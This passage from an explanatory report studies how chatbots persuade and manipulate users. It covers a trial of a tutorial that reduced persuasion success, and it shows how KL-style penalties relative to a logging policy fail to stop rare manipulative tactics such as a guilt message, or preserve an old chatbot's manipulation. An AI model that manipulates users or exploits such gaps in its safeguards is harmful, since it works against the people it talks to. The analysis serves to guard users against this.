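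The tutorial reduced the chatbot's odds of success by 42% (p = 0.045). For example, if a chatbot persuaded half of the people who saw the video, it would persuade about 37% of those who took the tutorial. The 95% interval is wide, running from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds, so the share persuaded after the tutorial could be anywhere from 49% to 26%. The final sample of 274 American adults, recruited online over two days, was too small to show reliably how the tutorial's effect varied between chatbots.

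The trial measures the effect of the tutorial, not the effect of the persuasion. Some people would presumably have chosen the promoted hotel anyway, and estimating their number would require a group that saw the same hotels without promotion. Still, the trial shows why an estimate of susceptibility may not last. A tactic may lose much of its power if users learn how chatbots persuade people, whether from a tutorial or from bad experiences. A warning label may not be enough. Fan and colleagues cite studies in which messages stayed persuasive even when readers knew that the messages came from an AI or might be biased.

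Success also varied with the request. After accounting for participants' backgrounds, the odds of success were 85% lower for the chatbot that asked for money without giving a reason than for the one that asked for donations to charity. A company that had tested only the charity request would have had little basis for predicting how the other would do.

Researchers can't test every tactic. Ten features that a message can either have or lack, such as a deadline or a compliment, produce 1,024 combinations, even without counting differences in timing or earlier conversations. Researchers can vary all ten at random and estimate the average effect of each, but a particular combination may have an effect that the averages don't predict. If the chatbot keeps learning after the trial, it may also start using a tactic that the trial didn't test, so trials have to continue for as long as the chatbot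 keeps changing.

### Acting without knowing

A company that can't run a trial can still avoid decisions that depend on what it doesn't know. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that researchers don't need an anchor for quantities that are the same under every reward function consistent with the choices. The effect of the fixed bonus on Ruth's and Sam's click rates is one such quantity. For other quantities, the company can report a range.

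A range may not settle what to do. The old cancellation chatbot kept 10% of customers, and the new one might keep anywhere from 8% to 28%. A manager who wants the best guaranteed result will keep the old one. A manager who wants to limit the largest possible missed gain will switch, because keeping the old one could forgo 18 percentage points, while switching could lose only 2. Neither manager has considered whether customers would be glad they stayed. If the company cares about harm to customers, it needs a range for that harm, which retention data can't provide.

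Engineers can also make a new policy pay a penalty for departing from the logging policy. If r(a) is the predicted success rate of message a, they choose π to maximise

Σ π(a) r(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The second sum measures how far π is from the logging policy π₀, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the solution, π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/λ). In the earlier example, a chatbot sent reminders 90% of the time, which kept 5% of customers, and discounts 10% of the time, which kept 20%.

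| Penalty λ | Share of discounts | Customers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 10% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 11% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 10.0% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 15.4% |
| No penalty | 100% | 20.0% |

The last column shows the downside of caution. Discounts are better at keeping customers, and the log contains plenty of evidence for this, but a strong penalty still eliminates most of the gain.

The penalty rules out any message that the old chatbot never sent, since π₀ is then zero, but it is much weaker against rare messages. Suppose the old chatbot sent the guilt message 1% of the time, in place of some reminders, and a simulator predicts that this message keeps 60% of customers. With λ = 0.1, the new chatbot will send it 65% of the time. If the simulator is wrong, the penalty will have done little to limit the damage. This matters particularly for language models, which give some probability to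 almost any message. With λ = 0.03, even a logged probability of one in a million would rise to about 85%.

A fixed limit is safer in such cases. The company could require that no message become more than twice as common as it was in the log, which would keep the guilt message at or below 2%. This limit would also rule out most improvements. Engineers would have to apply a similar limit to whole conversations, because a chatbot can combine common messages into a rare sequence.

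A penalty for straying from the logged behavior is only as safe as the chatbot that produced the log. If the old chatbot manipulated people, the penalty will preserve that habit and discourage the new chatbot from becoming more honest. The penalty protects users from untested tactics, but the company still needs other evidence to find out whether the familiar tactics are harmless.

The table below sets the remedies side by side.

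| Remedy | What it can identify | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor action | Immediate rewards, given δ and beliefs | The anchor's true value varies between situations |
| Different rules | Rewards, up to a constant | Users don't notice the change, or their tastes shift |
| Specified bias | Preferences behind biased choices | People have a different bias |
| Tasks with known goals | β or the planner | People choose differently when the goal is their own |
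| Uncertain decisions | Relative costs of two kinds of error | People misjudge the probabilities |
| Model of learning | The favourite, or all values under the logit formula | Tastes change instead of becoming clearer |
| Response times | β and utility gaps separately | Delays have other causes |
| Survey answers | Regrets and beliefs that behaviour hides | Answers have biases of their own |
| Shared judgements | Which behaviour to treat as a mistake | The judges share a prejudice |
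| Randomised trial | Average effect of a tested tactic | Other people, later periods or new tactics differ |
| Reported range | Limits on the answer | The assumptions behind the limits are false |
| Penalty for departures | Nothing new, but it limits reliance on guesses | The old policy was harmful, or a rare tactic looks very good |
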